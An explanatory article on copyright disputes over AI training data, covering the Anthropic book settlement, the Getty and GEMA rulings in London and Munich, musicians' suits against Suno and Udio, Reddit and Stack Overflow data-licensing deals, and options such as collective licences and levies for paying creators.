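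Copyright owners claimed more than 91% of the listed books, far above the usual rate in class actions. There were only 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 books. This suggests most writers preferred the money to a longer fight, though not that they were happy with it. Graeber, one of the three who sued, told NPR he was proud of getting "a meaningful number" out of Anthropic, but he hesitated to call it an outright win (*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, 2026).

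Some of those who opted out have sued on their own. Another group of writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, tried to sue Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity, Nvidia and xAI in a single case. A judge told them to bring separate cases, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. This makes each case simpler for the court, but the writers must pay for six cases instead of one.

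### Does a model contain copies?

European courts, by contrast, have concentrated on whether a model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training had happened in Britain. It argued instead that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over early versions that had put its watermark on some generated images. The judge later let Getty appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

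A week after the London judgment, a court in Munich reached nearly the opposite conclusion about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the words of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. The court concluded from this that the model contained the lyrics, and that storing them there was copying. It also held that Europe's exception for data mining did not cover this copying, because storing a song goes further than analysing it. The judgment was open to appeal.

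The evidence explains part of the difference. Song lyrics are short and appear on thousands of websites, so a language model easily memorizes them. Stable Diffusion rarely reproduces a picture that appeared only once in its training data. An illustrator who wanted to use the Munich reasoning would first have to get a generator to produce something close to one of their pictures, and most would fail.

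### Musicians against developers and labels

Musicians sued later than illustrators and had the advantage that one developer had described its training data. Suno, which generates songs, wrote in 2024 that it had trained on essentially all the music files of reasonable quality it could find on the open internet. Suno and its rival Udio argue that their training was fair use.

The large record companies sued first. In 2026, lawyers were gathering independent musicians for class actions against Suno and Udio. *Class Action Lawyers Fight for Indie Artists Exploited by Generative AI Training* (Boisvert, 2026) reported in July that at least 1,300 people had joined. They want Suno and Udio to disclose which recordings they used, which the labels had not demanded. Without that information, most independent musicians could not prove that a company had copied their songs.

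Some labels settled and licensed their catalogues. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner over their alleged licensing of recordings to Suno and Udio, according to Paste's *Artists speak out against their catalogs being used to train AI*. So a developer may have permission from a label whose musicians object.

Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing, the judge called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue. Her remarks suggest that fair use is still an open question even in the district where Alsup and Chhabria worked, though they are not a ruling.

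Nobody had filed a case in Australia by late November. Shine Lawyers, one of the country's largest firms, was investigating whether artists, authors and musicians could bring a class action against companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google. The Queenslander's *Artists eye class action over AI copyright ‘theft’* (2026) quotes the firm's head of class actions as saying "Our job is to find out whether Australian creators have a claim". The lack of a general fair-use defence in Australia would help the creators, but much of the copying probably happened in other countries, the same problem that ended Getty's main claim.

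### What Reddit and Stack Overflow sold

While artists and authors were suing AI companies, some platforms were selling those companies access to their users' posts. Reddit told investors in February 2024 that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. Reuters reported that one of these, with Google, was worth about $60 million a year. OpenAI signed deals with both Reddit and Stack Overflow that May. Stack Overflow has not said what OpenAI pays, or what Google pays under an earlier agreement.

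OpenAI paid Stack Overflow mainly for access to posts that anyone can reuse under CC BY-SA and that OpenAI could have found in an old data dump. Stack Overflow's OverflowAPI service gives customers new posts as they appear, in a convenient form, along with votes and other feedback about which answers are good. Paying for this service is quicker than scraping and avoids a lawsuit. OpenAI also got Stack Overflow's help in improving its models for programmers.

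Reddit's users likewise own their posts and only license them to the company, so Reddit could not easily sue for copyright infringement. When it accused Anthropic in June 2025 of scraping the site, it sued instead for breach of its user agreement and similar wrongs. A platform can therefore make money by controlling access to posts it does not own.

Stack Overflow's volunteers received nothing directly, mainly because they had agreed to terms that let the platform use their posts for free and promised them no share of its income. The CC BY-SA licence requires credit but not payment. The volunteers would have needed a contract entitling them to payment, and they had signed up years before anyone thought the answers were worth selling.

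Stack Overflow says the licensing money helps its community indirectly. Chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar said in 2023 that platforms should be paid so they could "reinvest back into our communities", according to *Data Does Not Want to Be Free*. When Stack Overflow later made a deal with OpenAI, the two companies also promised investment in "community-driven features".

This argument has some merit. Hosting millions of answers costs money, the site is still free to read, and it has lost the visitors who used to see its advertisements. Without the deals, it might have cut more staff or closed. But the company does not seem to have published what it earns from AI developers or how much of that it spends on the public site, so contributors can't check whether it has kept its promise. New features are weak evidence that it has, because a company trying to keep its product alive would build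 some anyway. If the purpose was to make communities "thrive", the collapse in new questions is a poor result, although chatbots would have drawn people away whatever the company spent.

When Reddit sold shares to the public in March 2024, it set aside 8% of them for moderators and active users. They had to pay the same price as other investors, so who benefited depended more on having savings than on having written good posts.

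### Dividing the money

Payments per work differ enormously:

| Payment | Number of works | Amount per work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement, $1.5 billion before costs | 482,460 books | $3,109 |
| Reddit's contracts, $203 million | about 17 billion posts and comments | 1.2 cents |
| A fund of $100 million (hypothetical) | 5.85 billion pictures | 1.7 cents |
| $60 million a year for Stack Overflow (hypothetical) | 59 million questions and answers | $1.02 a year |

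The third row uses the size of LAION-5B. An illustrator with 500 pictures in the dataset would receive $8.55 from a fund of $100 million. At the settlement's price per book, all the pictures would cost more than $18 trillion. Even a dollar per picture would come to $5.85 billion. So the price in the book settlement is not realistic for illustrators. It depended on high statutory damages and on registration rules that kept the number of books small.

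Voluntary deals give a better idea of what developers will pay. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 each to let Microsoft train on a book for three years, and kept $2,500 per book for itself. Authors could refuse. Reuters reported prices of one or two dollars per picture in 2024, but the sellers were archives with clear rights and good captions. Developers pay that price when they buy a few million chosen pictures, but they don't pay that much for billions of unsorted ones.

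The cost of finding people is a separate problem. The administrator of the Anthropic settlement expected to spend about $15 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). That is about $31 for each listed book. At that rate, finding the owners of LAION's pictures would cost $182 billion. Software could do some of the work for much less, but the cost would have to be extremely low to make a two-cent payment worthwhile.

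Under collective licensing, a society sells developers one licence for all its members' work and divides the fees among them. Songwriters have been paid for radio play this way for a century. In September 2025 STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, launched a licence for AI training that gives members a share of the developer's income. But songwriters already had societies with records of who wrote what. Most illustrators who post online belong to no such society, and neither do people who answer questions on Stack Overflow.

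A society could also pay an artist more when users ask for pictures in that artist's style, which would track the harm better than dividing the money by number of works. But this would work reliably only when users type the artist's name, so the money would go mostly to famous artists.

In some Nordic countries, a collecting society can license the work of people who have not joined, unless they object. This would cover nearly everyone, but like other opt-outs it leaves artists to object, including those who have never heard of the society.

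A levy would not require a licence. Many European countries already add a small charge to phones and blank discs to compensate artists for private copying. A similar charge of 1% on $10 billion of combined sales by AI developers would raise the $100 million in the table. Because the charge would vary with sales, it would be easier on small developers than a fixed licence fee. It would also bring in money whether or not the courts decide that training is fair use.

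Spreading that money evenly over 5.85 billion pictures would be pointless. If the fund instead paid working artists, and 200,000 qualified, each would get $500 a year. Somebody would have to decide who counts as a working artist, and hobbyists whose pictures helped to train the same models would get nothing. The fund could instead pay for grants, training or legal help. It could even help pay for servers at a site like Codidact, whose volunteers have no copyright claim to bring.

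A levy would still let developers use the work of artists who had said no. That matters a good deal to illustrators who never wanted to sell to developers, but it may not matter much to Stack Overflow's contributors, who gave permission long ago.
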